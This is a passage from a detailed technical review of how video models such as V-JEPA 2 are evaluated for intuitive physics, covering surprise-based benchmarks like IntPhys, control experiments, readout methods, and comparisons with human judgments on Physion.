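| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | Li and colleagues | 59.4 | 61.3 | 54.4 |

Predicting raw pixels does seem to lower a model's score on IntPhys. But Cosmos got the highest score with codes designed to reproduce the picture, so a high IntPhys score doesn't require the kind of abstract representation that V-JEPA learns. SALT's result suggests that the encoder and predictor don't have to be trained together either. Outside IntPhys, the advantage of predicting representations is much less clear. VideoMAEv2 beat SALT on GRASP, and no model in the table scored above 64% on InfLevel.

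Scores also depend on who runs the test. Garrido and colleagues reported 98% on IntPhys for V-JEPA with a huge encoder, nearly nine points more than Baldassarre and colleagues did. Cosmos-4B scored 99.5% in Baldassarre and colleagues' tests but 85.42% in the IntPhys 2 paper. Differences in settings or model versions may explain these gaps. A lead of five or ten points between models tested in different papers therefore means very little. Baldassarre and colleagues call these tests "a sanity check rather than a benchmark", which seems about right.

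### How much video it takes

Garrido and colleagues also trained V-JEPA on a much smaller dataset, a random 0.1% of the videos in HowTo100M, which contains about 15 years of footage. After training on this 128-hour sample, the model still scored above 70% on every IntPhys principle. A baby who is awake ten hours a day accumulates 128 waking hours in about 13 days.

The model trained on the same 128 hours of video about 2,000 times, because the team kept the total amount of training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video. This makes the comparison with babies less impressive.

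The kind of video mattered more than the amount. V-JEPA stayed close to chance when trained only on Something-Something-v2, a set of short clips of people handling objects, even though those clips are full of physical events. Training on tutorial videos worked best. The details of the training task mattered less. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by only about five points, and a small model with 115 million parameters still scored above 85%.

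### Is core knowledge necessary?

According to the core knowledge hypothesis, associated with Elizabeth Spelke, people are born with, or develop very early, specialised systems for representing objects, space, number and other agents. Some AI researchers therefore built representations of objects into their models by hand. Garrido and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary, because V-JEPA learned to detect violations of physics by training on ordinary video with a general method.

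This claim is about machines, and it can be true even if babies are born with core knowledge. The evidence is strongest for permanence, continuity and unchanging shape, but it depends heavily on IntPhys, where rendering noise may have inflated V-JEPA's score. On solidity, V-JEPA showed no significant gain on either benchmark that tested it, while infants detect some solidity violations at two and a half months. The results suggest that a general learner can partly acquire these expectations without a built-in notion of objects, but whether it can acquire them fully is still unknown.

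Tutorial videos also differ from what a child sees, because someone has chosen what to film and where to point the camera. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of footage from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. This model scored 50% on IntPhys 2. Three comparison models, including V-JEPA 2 and the V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials, scored between 52% and 54%. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and type of visual data may not be enough, and suggest that models may also need information about movement and action. A child gets this information when she pushes a cup off a table and can compare what she did with what happened next.

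The suggestion is plausible, but this experiment only weakly supports it. Every model scored near chance, so the test could not have shown whether one kind of footage was better than the other. The same tutorial model that scored 54% here scored above 70% on the IntPhys principles. Comparing the two kinds of footage requires a test that at least some models can pass.

Xu and Cai come closer to this. They trained a small V-JEPA on BabyView, 868 hours of similar head-camera footage. It scored in the mid-50s on IntPhys when they counted only prediction errors around the violation, and near 50% on Physical Concepts, another set of matched clips. Much larger models trained on internet video did considerably better.

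But the models trained on children's footage also got far less training. By Xu and Cai's estimate, the SAYCam model processed about 260 hours of video and the BabyView model about 1,500, counting repeats. The model trained on 128 hours of tutorials processed 30 years' worth, or about 260,000 hours. Su and colleagues checked that their model's training had levelled off, so more repetition might not have helped, but nobody has yet trained V-JEPA on a child's footage for as long as on tutorials.

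The learning method may matter as much as the footage. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a different model on BabyView. The model receives one complete frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and predicts the missing pixels. On a new test in which a hand moves one or two objects, it scored close to 100% in most categories. So did the released V-JEPA 2, but a version trained on BabyView did not.

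This test is much easier. The model is given the hand's final position, and its prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was. Nothing stays hidden, so the test doesn't measure object permanence. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a child's visual experience contains too little to learn from. Aw and colleagues propose a compromise in which the learning machinery and a few fixed procedures for getting answers out of it are innate, while knowledge about objects comes from experience.

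## Checking that surprise follows the physics

V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of IntPhys pairs. That is evidence of physical knowledge only if the error rose because the event was impossible, rather than because of unusual motion or rendering noise.

In 2026, researchers began to separate these explanations, using clips for which they predict different errors.

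### Flipping the clips

Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) argue in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* that unusual motion alone, such as an object teleporting, could explain V-JEPA's errors. To test this, they took clips from GRASP and IntPhys and mirrored them left to right, turned them upside down or played them backwards. All three changes preserve the speed and amount of movement, so a model that responds only to unusual motion should have about the same error as before. A model that has learned physics should have a higher error only when the change makes the event impossible.

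| Change to the clip | Is the event still possible? | V-JEPA's error on GRASP | V-JEPA's error on IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored left to right | Yes | No higher | Higher |
| Turned upside down | Not if gravity matters | Higher | No higher |
| Played backwards | Not if gravity or momentum matters | Higher | No higher |

On GRASP, V-JEPA's errors did what physics predicts. On IntPhys they did the opposite.

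The backwards GRASP clips are the best evidence in V-JEPA's favour. They contain the same frames as the originals, so the extra error has to come from the order of events. The upside-down clips are weaker evidence. In most video the floor is at the bottom and the light comes from above, so an upside-down scene looks odd even before anything falls.

The IntPhys results are harder to interpret, partly because a reversed clip is not always impossible. A ball that rolls past at a steady speed looks natural in both directions. *Temporal Reversal Asymmetry*, a short conference paper, compares V-JEPA 2's errors on forward and reversed versions of 380 simulated scenes. The difference was largest when objects visibly lost energy throughout the clip, and close to zero for motion that could run either way. VideoMAEv2's difference had the opposite sign. V-JEPA's error was not higher on the reversed IntPhys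 clips, which is the correct result if many of them show steady rolling.

The upside-down clips are harder to reconcile with physics because everything that stood on the floor now appears to hang from the ceiling, but a camera held upside down would record the same footage.

The mirrored clips are the most serious problem, because neither physics nor unfamiliarity readily explains the higher error on them. Everyday physics works the same way when left and right are swapped, and V-JEPA had probably trained on mirrored video. Xu and Cai trained their own V-JEPA by closely following the recipe in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), and they list horizontal flipping as part of the training.

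How serious this is depends on the size of the effect, which the conference poster's published abstract doesn't report. It gives only the direction of the differences, with no error values, sample sizes or model version. The effect could be tiny. On the IntPhys permanence clips, the impossible clip's error was only 0.008 higher than its partner's on average, so a slight imbalance between left and right could produce a reliable difference without revealing much about how V-JEPA represents objects. But V-JEPA's 98% also depends on differences of about that size. If mirroring a clip can shift the error by a similar amount, the IntPhys score is weaker evidence than it seemed.

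### A sphere above a platform or a gap

A November 2026 test by Hristov and colleagues has published numbers and a cleaner design. They used Kubric, a program for simulating and rendering scenes, to make videos in which a sphere falls towards a small platform that is either solid or split by a gap. The sphere either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling to a second platform below.

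| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Solid platform** | Possible: the platform holds it | Impossible: it passes through the platform |
| **Gap** | Impossible: nothing holds it | Possible: it drops through the gap |

The sphere's path when it stops is the same in both settings, and so is its path when it falls. A model that responds only to the path will get one row right and the other wrong, as with the ball and the brick in IntPhys 2.

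Each clip lasts four seconds. V-JEPA 2 gets the first second, when the sphere is still in the air, and predicts the representations of the other three. The sphere reaches the platform about 0.2 seconds into the predicted part. The two clips in each row start with identical frames, so the model makes the same prediction for both, and only the outcomes differ.

The team created 256 configurations by varying the sphere's size, position and colour, the moment of contact and the camera. They rendered all four cases of each configuration in three colour versions, for a total of 3,072 clips.

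V-JEPA 2's error was higher on average when the sphere stopped, whether it was over the gap or on the platform. The impossible clip's error was 0.0069 higher than the possible clip's over the gap, where stopping is impossible, but 0.0067 lower on the platform, where the sphere should stop. The intervals around both figures are narrow and far from zero. The pattern also held when the team shifted the colours throughout the clip.

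V-JEPA 2's errors depended fairly consistently on the path, not on whether the event was possible. With the gap, a random impossible clip had a higher error than a random possible one about 88% of the time, compared with 8% on the solid platform. A benchmark that used only the gap would have made the model look good. One that reported only the average difference across both settings would have made it seem to be guessing, because the two differences would nearly cancel out. Designers who use matched sets should report each row separately, because a score near chance does not mean that a model's responses are random.

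One possible explanation is that V-JEPA 2 predicts that a falling object will keep falling and doesn't sufficiently account for the platform. That would fit the earlier results on GRASP and InfLevel, where V-JEPA did better on gravity or permanence than on solidity. But stopping might also be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to support, and Hristov and colleagues did not identify the cause. They also averaged the error over the whole picture, so the extra error may come from the sphere or something else, such as its shadow.

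This result seems to conflict with V-JEPA's score on IntPhys, which also uses sets of four. A model that responded only to paths would have scored 50% there, and both V-JEPA models scored far higher. The models may handle the permanence and continuity of single objects better than support. Or they may have responded to the rendering noise in IntPhys, which correlates with the correct answer in both rows. Running the sphere test on permanence would help decide between these explanations.

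### One threshold for both settings

Hristov and colleagues tested how well V-JEPA 2's error could detect impossible events in single clips. They set an error threshold using 24 other configurations and applied it unchanged to the 256. The results below are for clips in their original colours. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of possible clips left unflagged and the share of impossible clips flagged.

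| | Solid platform | Gap | Both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible clips wrongly flagged | 100% | 37.9% | 68.9% |
| Impossible clips missed | 45.7% | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 27.1% | 80.7% | 53.9% |

The threshold flagged every clip in which the sphere landed on the solid platform and stayed there. In the clips with a gap, it flagged almost all the impossible ones but also more than a third of the possible ones. The combined score of 53.9% is slightly better than guessing, but it doesn't show that the detector treats an ordinary landing as a violation.

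All the scenes came from one simulated set-up, with four camera positions, a few colours and the same kind of lighting, so the result doesn't show how V-JEPA 2 would do on filmed objects, or on principles other than support and solidity. But one well-controlled counterexample is enough to show that a higher error need not mean a physical violation, and the effect is much too consistent to be due to chance in a few clips.

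### Still frames and changed colours

Hristov and colleagues also changed clips without adding new events. They used 192 videos from Physion++, a benchmark of simulated scenes in which objects of different masses collide, topple dominoes or push through water. They cut each video into 16-frame windows and compared each window with versions that repeated its first, middle or last frame 16 times.

Removing the motion from a video usually raised the prediction error, even though a still picture should be about the easiest video to predict. On average, about 84% of a video's windows had an error no higher than the average error of their still versions.

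However, a frozen frame can also violate physics. If the original shows a block toppling, the still version leaves it hanging at an angle. This could explain why the still version has the higher error, but an earlier pilot with ten videos provides evidence against it. Six of the videos contained a high-scoring stretch in which the average change between frames was below 0.01 grey levels out of 255. Almost nothing was moving in these stretches, so freezing the picture could hardly have left anything hanging, yet the still version had the higher error in all six.

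Colour also affected the error. Shifting the hue of a whole window, or darkening it by a fifth, slightly lowered the average error, although a steady colour change doesn't affect how the objects move. Changing the colour of only the last four frames had no clear average effect. A higher error could have been reasonable there, because an object that suddenly changes colour breaks an expectation.

For these Physion++ results, the scoring program encoded the future frames together with the context, so the future frames could influence the prediction. The sphere test does not have this problem. The still-frame and colour results therefore apply to one common way of computing the score, and could change if the program encoded the context without the future frames.

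The error does respond to dynamics in some models. Hristov and colleagues tested three models that take both video and an action as input: DINO-WM, JEPA-WM, and the model from *LeWorldModel*. When they kept the outcome the same but gave each model the opposite action as input, the error rose in all three.

That shows the models use the action, but not that the size of the error measures physical surprise, because changing an object's colour could raise the error more than the wrong action did. In one comparison, the team chose a colour change that altered the picture about as much as an action did. It raised DINO-WM's error by 0.050, while the wrong action raised it by 0.003. For JEPA-WM, the increases were 0.017 and 0.003.

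In PushT, a simulated task in which a blue agent pushes a grey block, turning the block blue raised LeWorldModel's error more than turning it orange in 233 of 256 trials, although both edits changed the pixels by about the same amount. This may be because blue normally marks the agent. But someone who knew only that the error had risen sharply could not tell whether the block had changed colour or moved by itself.

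### Measuring surprise where the violation happens

Most surprise scores average the error over the whole picture, and sometimes over the whole clip. Su and colleagues plotted the errors frame by frame for two pairs from IntPhys 2, one that all their V-JEPA models classified correctly and one that they all got wrong. In both pairs, the curves for the possible and impossible clips were very similar. They concluded that classifications based on the average error are "highly sensitive to noise".

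One remedy is to count only the error at the violation. Xu and Cai do this by comparing the outlines of the relevant object in the two clips. The violation starts at the first frame where the outlines differ, and its region is wherever they differ from then on. If a ball vanishes in one clip, for example, the region is the area that the ball occupies in the other. V-JEPA divides the picture into square patches, and any patch that overlaps the region counts. The score for a set of patches *R* is

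*D*(*R*) = average over *R* of (error on the impossible clip − error on the possible clip)

A positive score counts as a correct answer. *R* is the whole picture in the usual global score and the marked patches in the local score.

The local and global scores can disagree. Xu and Cai's model divides each picture into 196 patches. Suppose the ball's absence raises the error by 0.07 in four patches, while the error in the other 192 is lower by an average of 0.002. The local score is +0.07, but the global score is (4 × 0.07 − 192 × 0.002) / 196, or about −0.0005, so the model gets the pair wrong on the global score because of small differences in the background.

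A model can also be marked correct when its error at the violation is lower for the impossible clip. For one real pair, the local score was −0.0318, but slightly higher error elsewhere in the impossible clip brought the global score to +0.0007, which counted as correct.

Xu and Cai counted such cases among 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, using a small V-JEPA partway through its training on BabyView. Both scores use only frames from the violation onwards on this benchmark, so any disagreement comes from measuring the error in different places.

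| | Local score right | Local score wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Global score right** | 47 | 19 | 66 |
| **Global score wrong** | 24 | 60 | 84 |
| **Total** | 71 | 79 | 150 |

The model's accuracy is 66 / 150 = 44.0% with the global score and 71 / 150 = 47.3% with the local one. The two scores disagree on 24 + 19 = 43 pairs (28.7%), even though their accuracies are similar.

The 28.7% figure is less serious than it sounds. Random guessing on 150 pairs would usually get between 63 and 87 right, so both accuracies are compatible with chance. If a model has learned little about the test, it's not surprising for noise to move the two scores in different directions. The checkpoint also came from a low point in training. The two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs before training, 59% after 12,000 steps and 89% again at the end. Since the untrained network also reached 89%, high agreement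 isn't evidence of understanding either.

A more worrying case is the V-JEPA that Su and colleagues trained on SAYCam. On the continuity pairs from Physical Concepts, it scored roughly 80% with the global score and 54% with the local one. The drop suggests that most of its advantage came from somewhere other than the violation, so the global score alone isn't good evidence that a model can learn continuity from a few hundred hours of a child's view. For the much larger original V-JEPA, accuracy on continuity rose from about 68% with the global score to 73% with the local one. The 150 pairs cover five principles, so each of these percentages is based on a small number of clips. Still, the direction of the change can't be predicted, which is a good reason to report both scores.

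Localising should be especially useful on IntPhys, where faint background noise reveals the answer, because leaving out the background removes much of that clue. It does not help with unusual motion, because a teleporting ball breaks the rule and moves strangely in the same patches. To control for unusual motion, a designer still needs something like the flip test or the sphere test.

*PhysForce* (2026) uses V-JEPA's error to train a video generator. It counts the error only in regions where something relevant is changing, so that static backgrounds do not dominate, and it filters out clips that are static, too full of motion or visually degraded. The paper argues that the error measures more than smoothness, and reports that both steps improved the physics of the generated videos. This is decent evidence that the error carries some useful information about physics. But the need for the filters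 fits the results of Hristov and colleagues, because without filtering a generator could lower the error in ways unrelated to physics.

### What the model may know but not show

All of these results concern the error score. V-JEPA's representations could contain information about physics that barely affects this score. If so, a failed control would be due more to the measurement than to the model.

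Hristov and colleagues trained a readout on V-JEPA 2's representations of IntPhys 2 clips. It was 57.9% accurate (95% interval 54.2% to 61.8%) across four versions of each clip, three of them with changed colours or brightness. On the unaltered clips alone it scored 54.8%, and its lead over simple colour and motion statistics could have been due to chance. The same kind of readout could identify which of the four versions a clip was about 98% of the time. After a first analysis, the team also corrected how it had divided up the scenes, so the 57.9% result would benefit from a fresh test.

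The readout and the sphere test used different clips, so they can't show that V-JEPA 2 represented the solid platform correctly but failed to express it. Training a readout to tell the possible sphere clips from the impossible ones would test this more directly.

Researchers using readouts have found a much stronger signal on the original IntPhys. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained a readout on every layer of V-JEPA 2. Accuracy was close to 50% in the first third of the layers, then rose sharply to between 85% and 95%, peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. This suggests that the error score could miss physical information because it compares representations from the output end, where less of that information is easy to read.

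This result is harder to interpret because a readout trained on labels could have learned to detect the rendering noise in IntPhys. The near-chance accuracy in the early layers is evidence against that, because those layers should contain traces of the noise, though perhaps not in a form that a simple readout can use. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed the parts of the model that compare nearby frames, accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy at recognising objects in photographs fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. The judgement therefore depends on short-range changes over time, which include flicker as well as an object's path.

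Reversed video also provides evidence that does not involve IntPhys. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained readouts to name the action in real clips of people handling objects, then played the clips backwards. With V-JEPA's representations, the answer was more likely to switch to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling. On a measure that combines these switches with how far the representation moved, the V-JEPA models scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2.

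V-JEPA encodes the direction of events, which makes its higher error on backwards GRASP clips easier to believe. But a system could identify the direction of a push by tracking which way the pixels move, without being able to judge that a push is impossible.

Joseph and colleagues tested how closely these two abilities are connected. If V-JEPA 2 worked like a physics engine, it would presumably use an object's direction of motion to judge whether its path was possible, and the two kinds of information should overlap in its representations. Both became readable at about the same layer, but only 7% to 13% of the information that separated possible from impossible clips lay along the dimensions that encoded direction. Joseph and colleagues take this as support for the view that the model uses separate rules for separate tasks. The evidence is indirect, because a model could combine the two in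 ways that this comparison doesn't detect. But it fits the sphere test, where V-JEPA 2's error depended on the path and not on what was underneath.

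## Asking what happens next and comparing the answers with people's

A test can ask a model to predict how a clip ends instead of measuring the model's surprise. *Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) has the most detailed record of human answers of any test of this kind.

### Will the red object touch the yellow one?

Physion has eight kinds of simulated scene: toppling dominoes, stacks that may collapse, collisions, containers, falling objects, linked objects, rolling or sliding objects, and draped cloth. Each clip has one red and one yellow object, and the question is whether the two will touch before everything comes to rest. The full clips last 5 to 10 seconds, but people and models see only the first 1.5 seconds.

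Contact is a simple sign of a more complicated event. If a red block at the top of a tower ends up touching a yellow mat on the floor, the tower has probably fallen. Bear and colleagues built the scenes from plain toy blocks because familiar objects provide extra clues, such as the fact that cups usually stand on tables. Each scenario has 150 test clips, half of which end in contact. About 100 people per scenario practised on ten clips with feedback and then judged all 150.

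Most video models can't answer yes or no, so researchers train a readout:

1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in it changes.
2. Run the openings of 1,000 practice clips per scenario through it and store the representations.
3. Train a small classifier to predict from each representation whether the objects touch.
4. Run the test clips through the model and the classifier, and count the correct answers.

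The simplest readout is linear. It multiplies each number in the representation *z* by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

*P*(contact) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*z* + *b*))

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*.

In 2021, people averaged about 75% accuracy across the eight scenarios, and the best models that worked from video averaged about 64%. The DPI model reached human accuracy, but it received the exact position of every object from the simulator instead of video. Bear and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was identifying and locating objects from the pixels.

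The readouts also received each model's own prediction of what followed the cut. This did not improve accuracy, so whatever the video models got right came from cues in the first 1.5 seconds. When the readouts received the whole clip, accuracy rose by about nine points. The representations contained information about contact once it was visible, but the models had not predicted it.

### Properties that a picture doesn't reveal

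The objects in Physion all have the same density and elasticity, so a model never has to infer these properties. *Physion++* (Tung, Ding and colleagues, 2023) varies four hidden properties: mass, friction, elasticity and deformability. The first part of each clip reveals the property, for instance by showing whether one domino knocks over another. In many scenarios, a curtain then slides across while the simulator rearranges the objects, before the part that requires a prediction begins.

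In each pair of test clips, the second part starts with the same picture but ends differently because a hidden property differs. The starting picture alone is therefore not enough to predict the ending.

Tung and colleagues also tested the models on clips without the revealing part, which should lower the accuracy of any model that uses it. DPI-Net, which again received the simulator's data, fell from 75.9% to 60.1% accuracy on mass. SlotFormer, the best model that worked from video, scored 56.7% across all four properties with the revealing part and 56.2% without it, so it was probably not inferring the properties. People averaged only about 60%, which makes Physion++ a poor test of whether a model has ordinary human competence.

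### What a readout can learn by itself

The classifier trains on correct answers from the benchmark, so it can learn the benchmark's regularities. In Physion, the training and test clips come from the same simulator settings. If yellow objects beyond a certain distance were almost never touched, the classifier could score well using a representation that encoded distance, even if the model had learned nothing about how objects move. Bear and colleagues raise the possibility that their video models succeeded through shortcuts of this kind.

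A readout score depends on the readout as well as the model, because a more flexible readout can do more of the computation. Punzo and colleagues compared linear readouts with attentive ones, which can relate different places and moments in a clip. They used both types to classify clips from MVP, which come in pairs, as physically plausible or not. With a linear readout, V-JEPA got both clips in a pair right 47.5% of the time. With an attentive readout, the same frozen model got both right 95.0% of the time.

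Several safeguards help to separate the two.

**Unseen scenes.** At a minimum, all versions of a scene should go into the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the readout can recognise a scene it trained on. *Time-JEPA* (2026) applies a stricter rule to Physion. To test transfer to dominoes, it trains the readout only on the other scenarios. Success on this test is better evidence, because a readout trained on scenarios such as rolling balls is unlikely to have learned regularities in how dominoes are laid out.

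If a classifier trained only on simple pixel statistics, namely colours and differences between frames, matches the readout, the result can be explained without crediting the model with knowledge of physics. In the IntPhys 2 check by Hristov and colleagues, such a classifier scored at chance. It could still identify which colour or brightness change a clip had undergone 79% of the time, so it was able to learn from these statistics.

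As in surprise tests, untrained networks provide a baseline. Here it shows how well the network's structure and the classifier can do together when the network itself has had no training. This baseline can be well above chance, as it was on GRASP's support clips even without a classifier.

Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames of IntPhys 2 clips before showing them to the models. In one training run, the accuracy of V-JEPA 2's attentive readout fell from 78% of scenes to 55%. When they repeated a single frame throughout the clip, it fell to 18%, close to the 17% expected from random rankings. But the newer V-JEPA 2.1 stayed at 61% with shuffled frames, so its readout must have relied on information that doesn't depend on the order of events.

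Punzo and colleagues also retrained the readouts on shuffled labels, and accuracy collapsed. This shows that the readouts were not succeeding just because they were flexible enough to fit any labels. They also take the result as evidence against dataset artefacts, which seems wrong. If the impossible clips were marked by a flicker, shuffling would break the link between flicker and label too, so accuracy would collapse even if the readouts had relied on the flicker.

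### Similar accuracy, different answers

By September 2026 the gap between models and people on Physion had almost closed. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared V-JEPA 2 with VideoMAEv2 and DINOv2, which processes each frame as a separate image. All three had encoders of the same size. For each model, they trained eight attentive readouts from different random starting points and took the majority answer on each of the 1,200 test clips.

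V-JEPA 2's readouts averaged 73.2%, close to people's 74.2% and above VideoMAEv2's 67.7% and DINOv2's 66.9%. But V-JEPA 2's majority answer differed from the human majority on 26.4% of clips. When Li and colleagues randomly split the human raters into two halves, the two halves' majority answers differed on only 4.8% of clips.

Agreement rates can mislead, because two raters who flip coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

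κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this invented example, a model and a group of people judge 100 clips.

| | People: contact | People: no contact |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: contact** | 40 | 10 |
| **Model: no contact** | 15 | 35 |

The model and the people agree on 40 + 35 = 75 of the 100 clips. The model answers "contact" on 50% of clips and the people on 55%. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 50% of clips. So κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. κ is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

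Li and colleagues found a kappa of 0.91 between the two halves of the human raters, 0.80 between two halves of the eight readouts, and 0.48 between V-JEPA 2 and people. The gaps in accuracy varied a lot by scenario.

| Scenario | V-JEPA 2 | DINOv2 | People | V-JEPA 2 minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | 75.6 | 60.7 | 63.8 | +11.8 |
| Containers | 80.8 | 72.2 | 76.0 | +4.8 |
| Stacks | 80.3 | 72.2 | 75.5 | +4.8 |
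| Collisions | 83.8 | 70.6 | 80.3 | +3.5 |
| Falling | 69.7 | 66.2 | 74.0 | −4.3 |
| Cloth | 60.9 | 61.1 | 67.7 | −6.8 |
| Dominoes | 58.2 | 57.5 | 68.7 | −10.5 |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9 | 74.6 | 87.7 | −11.8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the models do well when the layout of the scene gives the answer and badly when the answer depends on a chain of future events. The domino results fit this, since V-JEPA 2 did barely better than a model that processes single images. The linking results fit less well. The paper counts linking as a geometric scenario, but DINOv2 scored 15 points below V-JEPA 2 on it, so V-JEPA 2's advantage there probably depends on motion.

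The team is cautious about the rolling result because some clips with a ledge are sensitive to how the simulator renders them. But Bear and colleagues found in 2021 that models came close to people on linking and fell far short on rolling, so the pattern isn't unique to V-JEPA 2.

### Is it a non-human strategy?

Li and colleagues conclude that the models probably rely more on statistical regularities than on simulating what happens next. The models do disagree with people, but comparing 26.4% with 4.8% overstates how much.

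The 4.8% measures how stable the majority answer of about 50 people is, not how often individuals disagree with it. If 70% of people expect contact on some clip, two random halves of the group will nearly always have the same majority, even though three people in ten disagree with it. On the hardest fifth of clips, where most people answered wrongly, the average person was right 30.7% of the time. Together with the overall accuracy of 74.2%, this implies that a typical person disagrees with the majority on about 18% of clips. V-JEPA 2's 26.4% is about 1.5 times that rate, compared with 5.5 times the 4.8%.

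V-JEPA 2 also makes many of the same mistakes as people. The human majority is right on about 80% of clips and V-JEPA 2 on about 73%. If their mistakes were unrelated, their answers would differ on 0.80 × 0.27 + 0.20 × 0.73 = 36% of clips.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the readouts. They scored 90.6% on their own training clips, which suggests they had partly memorised those clips. Two readouts of the same model also gave different answers on about 16% of test clips. Given the kappa of 0.80, this randomness cannot explain the whole gap. But the readouts had trained on about 8,000 clips with correct answers, while people had practised on ten. If all eight readouts learned the same pattern from those clips, that would lower their agreement with people without lowering their agreement with one another.

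The evidence about strategies is correlational, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They used 37 physical features of each clip, such as the number of distracting objects and whether the target was moving at the cut, to predict whether a model or the human majority would answer correctly. They then compared the weights given to the features. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the models' weights scored 0.60 to 0.75 with one another and 0.27 to 0.34 with people's. The contrast was weaker in the answers themselves. The three models agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of clips, and V-JEPA 2 agreed with people on 73.6%.

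The team also points out that V-JEPA 2 and people disagreed on only 10.5% of the clips in which the target was already touching when the clip stopped, compared with 26.8% of the others. One would expect this difference if forecasting caused the disagreement. But the first group has only about 38 clips, so 10.5% means four disagreements.

A larger problem is that disagreement with people is weak evidence of whether a model simulates. DPI simulates events step by step and matched people's accuracy in 2021, but its answers were uncorrelated with theirs on the clips that fool most people. Many of these clips have outcomes that are close to flukes, such as when a stack is on the verge of falling, and people may have correctly judged what would usually happen. The majority of people are wrong on about a fifth of all clips, so a perfect forecaster would disagree with them on those.

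So a different method isn't necessarily worse, but V-JEPA 2's results don't show that its method is better. On the clips that most people got wrong, it scored 50.4%, almost 20 points higher than people but no better than chance.

The comparison shows that an average near the human level can hide large gaps. V-JEPA 2 scored about as well as people on Physion overall, but it did not predict falling dominoes as well as they did.

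Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on Physion++. V-JEPA 2 scored 70.4%, well above the 2023 models, but disagreed with people on 50.1% of clips, about as often as if their answers were unrelated. If V-JEPA 2's score fell when the revealing part of the clip was missing, as DPI-Net's did on mass, that would be good evidence that it infers hidden properties. *PhysMind* (2026) avoids trained readouts on Physion++ by rebuilding the scene from the video and running it forward in a simulator. The simulator then supplies the forecast, so success is weaker evidence of what a video model has learned.

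### Reading physics out of video generators

In June 2026, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reported that readouts from video generators could detect impossible events more accurately than readouts from V-JEPA 2. This was surprising because generators are trained only to produce video, and their own videos often break the laws of physics.

The generators in the study are diffusion models, which make a video by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Real clips weren't made this way, so the researchers ran the process backwards, turning each clip into noise over 100 steps and recording the activity in every layer as they did so. They then trained linear readouts on this activity to classify single clips as possible or impossible.

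The readouts averaged 81.27% accuracy across IntPhys and InfLevel for a generator called WAN and 71.36% for V-JEPA 2. WAN's accuracy fell from 82% to 57% when the procedure used 20 backward steps instead of 100, although the clips could still be reconstructed with little loss of quality.

The generators' lead did not hold up on IntPhys 2, where they did about as well as the other models. It may also depend on the kind of readout. On the MVP clips, Punzo and colleagues found that the generator LTX-Video had the highest score of six models with a linear readout and the lowest with an attentive one:

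| Readout | LTX-Video | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| Attentive | 83.0% | 94.4% |

So a generator may hold its information in a form that suits a linear readout without holding more of it.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* also argues that generators construct the physical information themselves, because linear readouts trained on the compressed video that a generator works on scored 50%, which is chance. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) shows that this doesn't follow, because the information was already in the compressed video, but a linear readout couldn't extract it directly. Ghorbani measured how much each part of WAN's compressed video changed from one frame to the next and gave those amounts to a linear readout, which picked the right clip in 78% of IntPhys pairs.

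The size of frame-to-frame changes is a crude measure of motion, and it might also pick up the rendering noise that distinguishes impossible clips from possible ones in IntPhys. If such a crude measure does well on pairs, the other readouts may also have detected motion or noise, so a high readout score on IntPhys is weak evidence that a generator represents physical rules.

*GEOPHYS* (2026) flags impossible clips by measuring how smoothly a frozen model's representation changes over time, using statistics such as speed and acceleration. It calls the link between this smoothness and physical plausibility "purely statistical" and does not argue that the models represent physics.

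### What a model knows and what it uses

A readout that passes the safeguards shows that a representation contains information about the answer, which is fairly weak evidence of knowledge. A photograph of a leaning tower also contains information about whether the tower will fall, and a trained classifier might extract it, but the photograph has no physical common sense. A stronger claim about a model requires evidence that the model uses the information.

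*The Invisible Hand of Physics* tested how much each layer of WAN affects its output by adding noise to one layer at a time while the model generated videos, then measuring how much less plausible the results were. Noise reduced plausibility most in the early layers, peaking around layers 3 to 5, although readouts were most accurate at layer 22. The layer where information is easiest to read is therefore not necessarily the one that affects the output most.

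This experiment doesn't show that WAN uses the information the readouts detected. Noise disrupts everything a layer does, and the researchers judged plausibility with the same readouts. A better test would remove only the information about plausibility and have someone else judge the resulting videos.

Ghorbani tested the related claim that generators encode more about physics than their output shows. The models in this study generate human movement as a set of moving joints, so the physics of the movement can be calculated exactly. At every step, the model also produces an estimate of the finished movement. With the usual methods, the internal layers seemed to predict the body's final balance and flight better than this estimate did.

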